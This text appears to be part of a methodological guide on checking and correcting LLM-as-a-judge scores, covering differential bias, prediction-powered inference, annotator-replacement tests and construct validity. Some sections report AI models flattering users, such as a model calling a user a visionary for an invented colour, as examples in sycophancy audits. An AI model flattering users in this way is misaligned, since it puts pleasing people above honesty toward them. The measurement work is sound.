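The three authors checked the judge by rating 150 responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one or how the judge had rated it. The judge's ranking of the responses agreed with theirs about as well as their rankings agreed with one another (average rho of 0.83 and 0.82, respectively). However, its ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were lower than theirs in two of the three settings.

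| Setting | Human average | Judge's average | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | 2.1 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| General advice | 3.3 | 2.5 | −0.8 |
| Political questions | Nearly the same as the judge's | Nearly the same as the human average | About 0 |

The paper concludes that "such a constant offset cancels out" because the main measure is a difference, but the offset cancels only if it is the same for both groups of users. Only 8 of the 150 responses in the check came from conversations with non-gameable users, and those were included because of a coding error. The check therefore measured the offset for gameable users (b_A) but left the offset for non-gameable users (b_B) almost entirely unknown.

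The paper's averages suggest that the offset is not constant. Measured from the bottom of the scale, the judge averaged 0.7 and humans 1.1 for the therapy chatbot, where the responses were less harmful. For general advice, the judge averaged 1.5 and humans 2.3. The offset was twice as large for general advice, but the judge's average was about 65% of the human average in both settings. Two pairs of rounded averages cannot establish a rule, though they fit a judge that scores harm at about two-thirds of the human rating better than one that always subtracts the same amount.

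Responses to non-gameable users are probably mostly harmless, with ratings close to 1, and the judge's ratings cannot go below 1. If so, b_B would be close to zero and most of b_A would remain in the difference. If people's average ratings were 3.3 for gameable users and 1.3 for the others, the human difference would be 2.0, while this judge's difference would be about 1.3.

An error like this makes the measured differences too small, so it does not undermine the finding that training produced harmful behaviour. The study's main result, that larger models were less harmful than smaller ones in the therapy setting and more harmful in the other two, probably also holds. It rests on rank correlations within each setting, and shrinking every model's difference by the same proportion would not change the ranks. Comparing the size of the differences between settings would be less reliable, because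 the judge seems to shrink them in only two of the three. Rating 75 responses from each group of users would have tested the argument directly with the same number of ratings.

Errors can also cancel by luck. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compared two models on law and engineering questions, using two judges. In each subject, the errors largely cancelled for only one judge, and it was a different judge in each. A team that had tested a judge only on the subject where its errors cancelled would have had no reason to expect a problem on the other.

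### Measuring the error under each condition

The judge should not be told the condition, for the same reason that human raters should not. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that revealed too much. Nine models described short animations of moving triangles, and three automated judges rated how much intention each description attributed to the triangles. For one type of clip, the judges' prompt included the expected score, taken from human participants. Removing it lowered the average rating for those clips from 2.46 to 2.31. The prompt still included a label for the type of clip, which the human raters in the original study had also seen.

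Asking judges to explain their ratings is unlikely to reveal this kind of influence. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges most favoured answers labelled as written by an expert, followed by those labelled as written by an ordinary person, then those labelled as machine-written. Most judges never mentioned the label in their explanations.

Blinding removes only the errors that come from knowing the condition. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that eight judges ranked their own models' answers 1.24 places too high on average when they could not see who had written them. Showing the names reduced this by only 0.09. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found instead that labelling a text as the judge's own raised its rating, while the true author made no clear difference. That study compared texts matched for quality,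 which may explain the different result. A team cannot know in advance which pattern its judge will follow, so it needs to measure the error as well as hide the condition.

The team can calculate b_A − b_B from the existing 200 matched pairs by subtracting the human difference from D for each drawing and averaging the results. In the earlier example, this average was 0.2. If the individual results have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval is 0.03 to 0.37, so D is too large on average, though perhaps only slightly.

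Matching makes this estimate more precise because errors common to both replies to a drawing cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 under each condition and a correlation of 0.5 within pairs. The interval is then ±0.17 with 200 matched pairs, but ±0.24 if the replies under A and B are about different drawings.

An interval that includes zero does not show that the errors are equal. Crayton recommends deciding in advance how large a distortion would be acceptable. If the team can tolerate a distortion of up to 0.1 in either direction, the whole interval must lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With a standard deviation of 1.2, this requires more than 550 pairs even if the judge's errors are exactly equal in the two conditions. Yes-or-no labels can require even more data. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between false-positive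 rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 responses per condition that lack the property.

The team should also report b_A and b_B separately, each with an interval, and plot the error for every reply, with A and B side by side. The plot can show whether a few extreme replies account for the difference, or whether the judge's ratings under A are bunched at the top of the scale. A second plot of error against reply length would show whether the judge overrates long replies.

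To see whether the judge's error changes with warmth, the team should plot it against the average of the human and automated ratings. Plotting it against the human rating alone would produce a downward slope even if the error did not change with warmth, because a human rating that is too high by chance makes the judge's error look too low.

If the team finds a cause in these plots, it can rewrite the judge's instructions or choose another judge before trying formulas that correct the score. Either change creates a new scorer with its own errors, so the team needs to check that scorer on pairs not used to find the problem.

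## Correcting the score with human labels and deciding whether to rely on it

New instructions or a different judge may shrink the gap between b_A and b_B without closing it. The team can use the human labels that reveal the remaining gap to correct for it. The team then has to decide whether the judge adds any information beyond the labels alone.

### Correcting yes-or-no scores

In an earlier example, a scorer reported that 45% of outputs under A and 24% under B had some property. Its false-positive rate f was 10% and its false-negative rate m was 20% in both conditions. A team that knows f and m can work backwards to the true share:

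true share = (reported share − f) / (1 − f − m)

This gives 50% for A and 20% for B, so the difference rises from 21 percentage points to the correct 30. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The team should estimate f and m separately in each condition. In the earlier example, the true share was 20% under both conditions, but the false-positive rate was 25% under A and 10% under B. If m is also 20% in both, the scorer's uncorrected shares are 36% under A and 24% under B. Correcting each share with the error rates from its own condition gives 20% both times. Correcting both with B's error rates gives 37% and 20%, which increases the false difference from 12 points to 17.

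Error rates from a few hundred labels are themselves uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that takes this into account. Let s be the reported share among n outputs, p the corrected share, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of labelled outputs with and without the property. The squared standard error of p is

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² m(1 − m)/n₁] / (1 − f − m)²

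The three terms in the numerator represent the uncertainty in s, f and m. The method also adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct label to the counts used to estimate f and m, so that a scorer with no mistakes in a small sample doesn't appear perfect. It makes a similar adjustment to s and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. In simulations with 1,000 outputs and 200 labels, the 95% interval contained the true share about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw share almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true share.

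With 2,000 outputs and 200 random labels in each condition, the corrected difference in the first example would be 30 points, plus or minus 10. This assumes that A and B use different items. With matched items, the team should resample whole items. The human labels alone would give a margin of error of 9 points, so the team would have gotten a slightly more precise estimate without the scorer.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with two equal error rates has to be right at least 85% of the time to beat the human labels alone, even in the most favourable case of a true share of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

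### Sharing error rates between conditions

Labelling outputs from only one condition and using the same f and m for both would halve the cost. With shared error rates, f cancels in the subtraction:

corrected difference = reported difference / (1 − f − m)

If the scorer does better than guessing, this correction enlarges the reported difference without changing its sign. A difference with the wrong sign will therefore look larger after the correction.

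*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges assessed the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, without seeing the models' final answers. Gemma 3's actual lead in accuracy was 4.8 percentage points. The table shows the estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
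|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Error rates from Qwen's answers used for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered estimate, described below | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Both judges were much more accurate on Qwen's reasoning than on Gemma 3's. For Gemma 3, 1 − f − m was only 0.09 with one judge and 0.18 with the other, where 0 means guessing. No correction was satisfactory with judges this poor. Dividing by such small numbers made the separately corrected intervals too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimates had the right sign but were about three times too large, and the interval for the first excluded the true value.

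Sharing a correction between two models can give the wrong result even when the judges' accuracy does not differ significantly between them, as happened on the mathematics questions. The true gap was 0.3 points in Gemma 3's favour, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

### Correcting ratings

Extending the Rogan-Gladen method to a 7-point scale would mean estimating how often each human rating receives each automated rating, which takes 42 separate probabilities per condition. Correcting an average is much easier. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a general method for combining a few human labels with many automated predictions, without assumptions about how the predictions were made. For the drawings, it gives

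corrected difference = average D on all drawings + average of (human difference − D) on the labelled drawings

Suppose a second version of the flattery study finds an average D of 0.80 on 2,000 drawings. The team then has both the judge and the raters score another 200 drawings, chosen at random from the same source. On these drawings, the average D is 0.75 and the average human difference is 0.45. The judge's average is 0.30 too high, so the corrected difference is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50.

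The same sum can be written as 0.45 + (0.80 − 0.75). This starts from the human average and uses the judge only to adjust for slight differences between the labelled drawings and the other 2,000. The judge's average gap was smaller on the labelled drawings (0.75) than on the others (0.80), so people would probably have found a larger gap on the others too. A judge with a large constant error can still be useful because the error is in both 0.80 and 0.75 and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

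The standard error has one part from each set of drawings. If D has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the human difference minus D has one of 0.9, it is

√(1.2²/2,000 + 0.9²/200) = 0.069

and the 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.64. Human differences with a standard deviation of 1.1 would give 1.1/√200 = 0.078 on their own, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.60. For all its 2,000 extra drawings, the judge has narrowed the interval by only about a tenth.

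Part of the problem is that the formula takes the judge's adjustment of 0.05 at face value. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, multiply it by a weight w, which they choose to make the standard error as small as possible:

corrected difference = 0.45 + w × (0.80 − 0.75)

A weight of 1 gives the plain correction, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best weight, w, is the covariance of D and the human difference, divided by the product of the variance of D and 1 + n/N, where n is the number of labelled drawings and N is the number of unlabelled ones. Here the covariance is 0.92, so w = 0.92/(1.44 × 1.1) = 0.58. The estimate becomes 0.48, with a standard error of 0.058 and an interval from 0.37 to 0.59.

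If the weight w is chosen well, a poor judge does little harm in large samples, because w falls towards zero. The prediction-powered estimate also works for yes-or-no labels. In the earlier example with 200 labels per condition, it would give a margin of about 7 points, compared with 10 for the Rogan-Gladen correction and 9 for human labels alone. Rogan-Gladen is better when the property is more common in the labelled set than in the full set, for example because the labels come from an older study. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan-Gladen remains accurate in this case if f and m are the same in both sets, while the prediction-powered estimate does not.

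The prediction-powered estimate works only if the labelled drawings are a random sample and the team has not used them to adjust the judge's prompt. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even changing a few words of the prompt after looking through disagreements would make the judge's error look smaller on the labelled items than on the others.

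The correction changes the average of D but not the values for single drawings, so it can't show which drawings produced the most flattery. It also can't remove a bias that the human raters share, such as a preference for longer replies.

### How much labelling a judge saves

For the average difference, a judge's usefulness depends on the correlation between D and the human difference, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show for paired designs. With the best weight, n labelled drawings are as informative as

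n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

drawings rated by people alone, where ρ is the correlation between the differences. In the example, ρ is 0.70. The table shows how many human-rated drawings the 200 labelled ones would be worth at other correlations, with the standard deviations of the human difference and D still at 1.1 and 1.2.

| Correlation between D and the human difference | Plain correction | Best weight |
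|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 121 | 218 |
| 0.50 | 164 | 259 |
| 0.70 | 254 | 358 |
| 0.80 | 355 | 478 |
| 0.90 | 579 | 759 |

Below about 0.6, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge's scores. At 0.70, it helps no more than having people rate 54 more drawings. At the earlier price of $1.20 per drawing for three raters, 254 human-rated drawings would cost $305. The mixed design costs $315 ($240 for raters and $75 for the judge), so the plain correction saves no money.

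With the best weight, the same judge is worth using, because matching the result with human ratings alone would cost $430. The judge saves about a quarter of that, far less than you would expect from the cost of rating 2,000 drawings, which is $2,400 with human raters and $68 with the judge. When the team has to collect human labels anyway, the alternative to using the judge is collecting a few hundred more labels.

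Earlier attempts had similar results. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) combined human ratings with the automated metrics of the time and reduced costs by only 7% to 13%. They proved that no unbiased estimator could do better with the same metrics and ratings. They concluded that saving more would require better metrics and a better question for the human raters.

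Scoring more drawings would help very little here. Even an unlimited number would make the 200 labels worth only 389 human ratings, up from 358. A higher correlation would help much more, as the table shows. If D had a reliability of 0.70, averaging four judge runs would raise the correlation to about 0.79 and make the labels worth about 465 ratings. But the extra runs on all 2,200 drawings would cost $224, while collecting the additional 107 ratings from people would cost only $128. A clearer definition of warmth, given to both the judge and the raters, could raise the correlation at almost no cost.

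The team can also choose which kinds of items to label more heavily. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of items where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. If the judge did well on landscapes and badly on portraits, the team could label a larger share of the portraits, provided it sampled at random within each group and weighted the results to account for the different sampling rates.

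Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge becomes worthwhile when ρ² reaches about 0.4 (a correlation of 0.63) and isn't worth using below 0.2 (a correlation of 0.45). These thresholds are reasonable for planning, although the break-even point depends on prices. For the drawings, the break-even correlation is just over 0.5 at the best weight. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, which is enough for the method to work but usually too few for a precise estimate.

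The team can calculate how many labels it needs in advance if it estimates the correlation in a pilot study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2, it would need human ratings for 238 drawings if it used only human ratings. If the judge also scored 2,000 other drawings and the correlation were 0.70, it would need human ratings for 130.

### High agreement does not remove the need for correction

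Researchers often skip the correction when their judge agrees well with people. Arawjo tested this by simulating studies in which the conditions did not differ and the judge was biased. On rating scales, tests on the uncorrected scores produced the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which many papers would call "almost perfect". This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small consistent error looks statistically significant. With yes-or-no labels, better agreement did reduce the risk, but a judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 could still have a false-positive rate of about 37% instead of the intended 5%. Tests with a prediction-powered correction stayed close to 5%.

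Correction can leave an interval too wide to settle the question, as in Crayton's first comparison. A team may therefore want to show that its judge is good enough to use without correction. Two recent tests offer a formal way to justify replacing human raters, using agreement among people as the benchmark.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an LLM judge matches a group of human raters about as well as one of the group's members does. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

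Suppose three raters and a judge each say which of two replies is warmer, for 100 drawings. The researchers first set aside one rater, Ana. For each drawing, they count how many of the other two raters agree with the judge and how many agree with Ana. The judge does at least as well as Ana on 83 drawings, and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 85. (Ties count for both.)

Ana is slightly ahead, but because a judge is cheaper, the test subtracts a margin from Ana's share, typically 0.10 if the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 if they are trained and 0.20 if they are experts. With a margin of 0.15, the judge wins against Ana because its share of 0.83 is significantly higher than 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.70 (p = 0.01). With a margin of 0.10, it would not win (p = 0.08).

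The researchers repeat this for the other two raters and adjust the p-values for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Two of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tested involved images. In one, six trained raters scored features of skin lesions, such as colour and asymmetry.

| Model | Correlation with the raters | Share of raters it won against | Result |
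|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.73 | 100% | Pass |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 67% | Pass |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.70 | 17% | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0% | Fail |

One model won against everyone and another won against no one, although their correlations differed by only 0.06. All four models passed on colour features but struggled with shape. In the second dataset, crowd workers described abstract figures made of tangram pieces, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash passed. Newer models may do better than these old ones, but the results still show that a judge can qualify for one visual quality and not for another in the same images.

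### Raters who saw different items

The alternative annotator test needs raters who each labelled many of the same items, but in large studies each person may label only a few. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by comparing whole panels. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and calculates Krippendorff's alpha for both the all-human panel and the mixed one. It repeats this many times with resampled items. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha is no more than a small margin below the human panel's.

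The margin is a tenth of the distance between the human alpha and 1. If the human alpha is 0.60, a judge can replace one person as long as alpha falls by no more than 0.04. For ratings of photo captions in one dataset, the human alpha was 0.87, so the margin was only 0.013. No judge passed on those captions, although the best one lowered alpha only to 0.85.

Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. One image dataset also had independent correct answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test can identify accurate labellers when people largely agree.

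The test is harder to apply to preferences because people often agree very little about them. Alpha among people was only 0.12 in two datasets of preferences between generated images, 0.04 for generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. In simulations, a judge that answered at random could pass the test when alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, which would rule out all four datasets.

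### Why passing does not validate the difference

Both tests assess labels on single items, so a judge can pass them and still distort the difference between conditions. Suppose half the replies are truly warm under both A and B. Each human rater mislabels 10% of replies, equally in both directions, so the human labels give 50% warm under each condition. A judge mislabels 8% under each condition, but all its errors under A are cold replies labeled warm, and all its errors under B are warm replies labeled cold. Its labels therefore give 58% warm under A and 42% under B, a 16-point difference when the true difference is zero. Yet the judge is more accurate than any of the raters and would probably pass either test with enough items.

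The tests are more relevant to the question when they use labels for pairs, such as which of two replies is warmer. But they still measure only how often the judge agrees with people, not whether its mistakes favour one condition.

We can apply the leave-one-out idea to the average difference itself. Suppose the three raters in the second flattery study have average differences of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55, and the judge's is 0.75 on the same 200 drawings.

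| Rater set aside | That rater's average | Average of the other two | Rater's distance from them | Judge's distance from them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Second | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

In every row, the judge is further from the remaining raters than the missing rater is, by 0.10 to 0.30. It would clearly fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of, say, 0.05. For that test, the team would set the margin beforehand, resample whole drawings, and check whether the upper limit for the judge's extra distance stays below the margin.

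### An equivalence test with a fixed margin

The earlier check on the judge's distortion, b_A − b_B, is more direct. The judge passes this equivalence test if the whole interval for the distortion lies between minus the margin and plus the margin. The test normally uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, so the 95% interval in the earlier example was stricter.

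In the second study, the average distortion is 0.30, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.40. The whole interval lies above the margin of 0.1, so the judge's distortion is clearly larger than the margin, which is a stronger finding than a failure to show equivalence. The team should report the corrected score of 0.48, which still supports the claim that replies are warmer under A.

If only an exaggerated difference would be harmful, the team can use a one-sided test. But a company that wants to show its model does not flatter users should worry most about a judge that understates the difference.

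The margin should depend on the smallest difference that would matter. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) applies this idea to models that stand in for people in studies. Its procedure rejects a model whose bias is as large as the smallest effect of interest. In its sample-size formula, a bias half that large quadruples the required sample, other things being equal. The formula assumes that bias shrinks the measured effect. When a judge exaggerates the effect, as this one does, a larger sample would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong figure.

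Showing equivalence takes many labels. Suppose the judge has no distortion, and the human difference minus D has a standard deviation of 0.9. For an 80% chance of passing, the team would need about 175 drawings with a margin of 0.2 and about 700 with a margin of 0.1. If the true distortion were 0.05, the team would need about 2,000 drawings with a margin of 0.1.

People's ratings of 700 drawings would already measure the human difference to within about 0.08 without the judge, so for a single study it makes little sense to collect that many labels just to justify using the raw score. The team can use its labels in the corrected estimate instead. An equivalence test is more worthwhile if the team plans to use the same judge for dozens of later comparisons without new labels. The test should then cover several models and prompts, and the team should check the distortion for each, because the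 distortion may differ between models even if it is the same for two prompts.

The analysis plan should fix the margin, the number of drawings and the correction method in advance, so that a team can't choose a margin of 0.2 after finding a distortion of 0.12. It should also specify what the team will do if the judge fails, such as report the corrected difference, or only the human difference if the correlation is too low.

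## What a validated score shows about the underlying phenomenon

The second flattery study produced a corrected difference of 0.48 points, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.59. This is good evidence that people find the model's comments warmer when the drawing is the user's own. It is weaker evidence that the model flatters its users, because that conclusion depends on several inferences, and the human ratings test only some of them.

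The inference starts with the judge's ratings, which the correction has already brought into line with human ratings. The human ratings then have to represent how the model behaves. The rated drawings were a random sample from the team's collection, so the result holds for that collection and those two prompts. Real users may write longer messages, send photographs of pottery or ask for honest criticism, and the team would have to test such cases before making claims about them. Finally, the extra warmth has to be flattery, meaning more praise than the work and the situation warrant.

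### Convergent and discriminant validity

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether a test measures the property it is named after. They recommended measuring several properties with several methods and comparing all the correlations. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other methods of measuring the same property. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of different properties, even when those use the same method. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* applies both ideas to computational measurements.

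For the drawings, art teachers who don't know whose drawing it was could mark the undeserved compliments in each reply. If D reflects flattery, undeserved compliments should increase most under A for the drawings with a large D. D should be less closely related to increases in reply length or general politeness.

Two scales can agree merely because the same rater fills in both. An automated judge that rates warmth, accuracy and helpfulness in one run may give a pleasant reply high marks on all three. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It also affects human raters, which is one reason to use more than one method.

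### The Gemini sycophancy audit

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight Gemini models with 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. A Gemini judge scored 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for flattery, truthfulness and refusal. The refusal score also determined a yes-or-no verdict on whether the model had gone along with the request.

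The flattery score and the verdict can diverge widely. One user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked to be told it was a breakthrough. The model called the user a visionary and brought up Leonardo da Vinci. The judge gave this reply the maximum flattery score, but the verdict was a refusal. Across all responses, the verdict explained only 29% of the variation in the judge's own flattery scores.

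Five people rated 73 of the responses, with about three ratings for each. The judge's verdict matched the human consensus on 70 of them, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. But the consensus put only nine responses in the failing category, and the judge missed three of those. The interval for kappa runs from 0.42 to 1.00, and one more miss would have lowered kappa to 0.69. Keough points out that the 0.78 is evidence about the verdict and not about the scores. For the flattery scores, the correlation between the judge and the people was only 0.23.

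The raters did not agree well with one another either. Fleiss' kappa was 0.31 on the responses that all five had rated. Cohen's kappa between pairs of raters averaged 0.58 on the verdict but 0.21 on the flattery scores. An earlier version of the paper gave a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71, which Keough withdrew because the released data did not reproduce it. That figure apparently came from an early draft that used 18 responses and left out a rater who agreed with nobody else.

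Keough was one of the five raters, and three of the others were family members. The raters did not know which model had written each response, but they were not blinded to the study's hypotheses. The paper discloses all this and treats the human ratings as a consistency check rather than independent evidence.

A larger, independent panel would not necessarily solve the remaining problem, which is that the raters may not have separated flattery from compliance.

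| Ratings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flattery: judge and people | 0.23 |
| Refusal: judge and people | 0.25 |
| Flattery and refusal: both rated by people | 0.71 |
| Flattery and refusal: both rated by the judge | 0.07 |

By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the two correlations between the judge's scores and people's ratings of the same property should be the highest in the table. Instead, the highest is between people's ratings of flattery and their ratings of refusal, which are supposed to be different properties. (Its match with the withdrawn kappa is a coincidence.) When people rated a response as more flattering, they usually also rated it as less of a refusal. The judge kept the two properties apart, but its scores agreed so little with people's ratings that this separation doesn't show it measured either one correctly.

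The prompts may explain why people merged the two. When a user wants to hear that Blellow is a breakthrough, refusing the request and declining to flatter are nearly the same thing. A refusal scale also has no clear meaning when the prompt asks for nothing harmful. Keough had three more judges score 1,200 of the responses, and in at least a quarter of their written explanations they noted that the prompt had asked for nothing harmful.

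All three additional judges also separated flattery from refusal, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.41, so the separation is not specific to one model, though it could still reflect a tendency that language models share. The correlation of 0.23 between the judge and people may be lower than it would be for typical responses, because Keough chose responses on which the judge's repeated votes had disagreed.

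The audit's conclusions about conditions depend on which construct it measures. Keough compared a short instruction not to accept false premises with an elaborate reasoning procedure. The models refused almost equally often, 99.9% of the time with the short instruction and 99.4% with the procedure, but their average flattery scores were 1.16 and 1.42. The audit has too few human ratings to establish whether people would notice that 0.26-point difference.

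### What people mean by flattery

More specific questions can help raters distinguish related properties. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed eight questions about text conversations with chatbots, using ratings from 877 people. The answers formed three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement about the conversation. A single warmth rating could rise with either obsequiousness or excitement, but people trusted obsequious chatbots less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two samples) and excited ones more (0.24 and 0.25).

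The researchers compared chatbots told to flatter the user with chatbots told to challenge the user. The table shows the gap between the two groups in points on a 5-point scale.

| | People, two samples | GPT judge | Claude judge | Gemini judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 and 1.19 | 2.55 | 2.45 | 2.24 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 and 1.27 | 2.09 | 2.45 | 1.97 |
| Excitement | 0.42 and 0.40 | 2.16 | 2.21 | 1.85 |

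Automated raters distinguished the two kinds of chatbot in the study by Rehani and colleagues, who conclude that such raters can do what human raters do. But the automated raters' gap for excitement was about five times as large as the human raters' gap, and their gaps for all three properties were similar in size, which looks like a halo effect. The automated raters scored 838 conversations and people rated only a small selection, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

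Here people distinguished between properties that the judges treated as one, the reverse of the pattern in the Gemini audit. The team studying drawings therefore can't assume that either kind of rater will tell warmth from flattery. The team could add the obsequiousness questions to the rating form and check whether the obsequiousness score also rises under A.

### Similar overall ratings with different reasons behind them

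A judge can also agree with people about which output is better while responding to different features. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of generated images on overall quality and six attributes, including aesthetics, anatomy, style and whether the requested objects were present. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the same pairs.

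People's overall ratings correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, which did correlate strongly with Claude's overall ratings. GPT-4o's ratings of the separate attributes barely correlated with one another, while people's often did.

GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's and a kappa of only 0.18, so Parthasarathy and colleagues are generous in describing the models as well aligned with people on overall quality. Disagreement among people is probably not the main reason for the low agreement, since college students' ratings correlated with the researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88 on a subset of the data. One person gave all seven ratings for each pair, so a halo effect could have strengthened the links between attributes in the human ratings.

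If the judge and people rate images for different reasons, D can be misleading when a new condition improves one attribute and harms another. Suppose people's overall rating rises by 0.6 for each point of aesthetics and 0.1 for each point of object presence, while the judge's rises by 0.3 for aesthetics and 0.4 for object presence. A new image generator gains a point for including the requested objects but loses half a point for aesthetics. People's overall rating falls by 0.2, and the judge's rises by 0.25. The judge could still have agreed with people quite well on earlier images in which both attributes improved together.

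A judge may also be unable to detect the attribute that changed. In a separate test with computer-generated bodies, a human evaluator distinguished normal joints from distorted ones 78% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude did so 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they tended to mark energetic poses, such as kicking a ball, as impossible. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may do better, but a study of whether a new generator draws more realistic bodies would still need to test its judge on bodies specifically.

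### Edits that should and should not change the score

Researchers can test what a judge responds to by editing outputs and checking which edits change its verdict. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues define two quantities for this:

S = share of edits that preserve the property after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of edits that change the property after which the verdict changes

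A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both useless judges 0.5, so a study should report the two separately.

The 31.9% sensitivity reported earlier is an average, and sensitivity varied widely between judges and between kinds of edit. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56% of the edits that made a scientific claim overreach its evidence. On average, judges changed their verdicts after 44.5% of edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". If condition A made a model drop its hedges and condition B made it generalise too broadly, these judges would probably make A look better than it was.

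People have to confirm which edits are relevant. The researchers first padded some sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", expecting the meaning to stay the same, but a majority of the three annotators thought the claim had changed in 31 of 46 cases. After a filter removed such phrases, the number fell to 5 of 46. Without the annotators, the study would have penalised judges for noticing a real change.

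For the drawings, the team could reorder sentences or change line breaks in the replies, and separately add or delete one sincere compliment. Blinded raters would confirm that only the compliments affected warmth. Making the same formatting change in both replies should leave D unchanged. Adding a compliment only under A should raise D by about as much as it raises the human difference.

Agreement with human votes alone doesn't show why a judge prefers one answer to another. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. They could not determine whether people were voting for length itself or for qualities that longer answers tend to have, so a judge that agrees with those votes could be favoring either.

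### From a difference to a preference

Even a perfectly measured difference may not be a preference in the ordinary sense. In studies that give a model a conflicting image and text, for example, a high share of text-based answers may mean that the model favours text or that the text provided stronger evidence.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by blurring the images. The table shows results for a Qwen3 model, which answered correctly from the text alone 88% of the time.

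| Image | Correct from the image alone | Follows the image in a conflict | Follows the text in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| Slight blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
| Medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| Heavy blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

Slightly blurring the images turned an apparent preference for images into one for text. With heavy blur, the model could still answer most questions from the image alone, but it hardly ever followed the image when the text contradicted it. A person who trusted whichever source was clearer would behave in much the same way.

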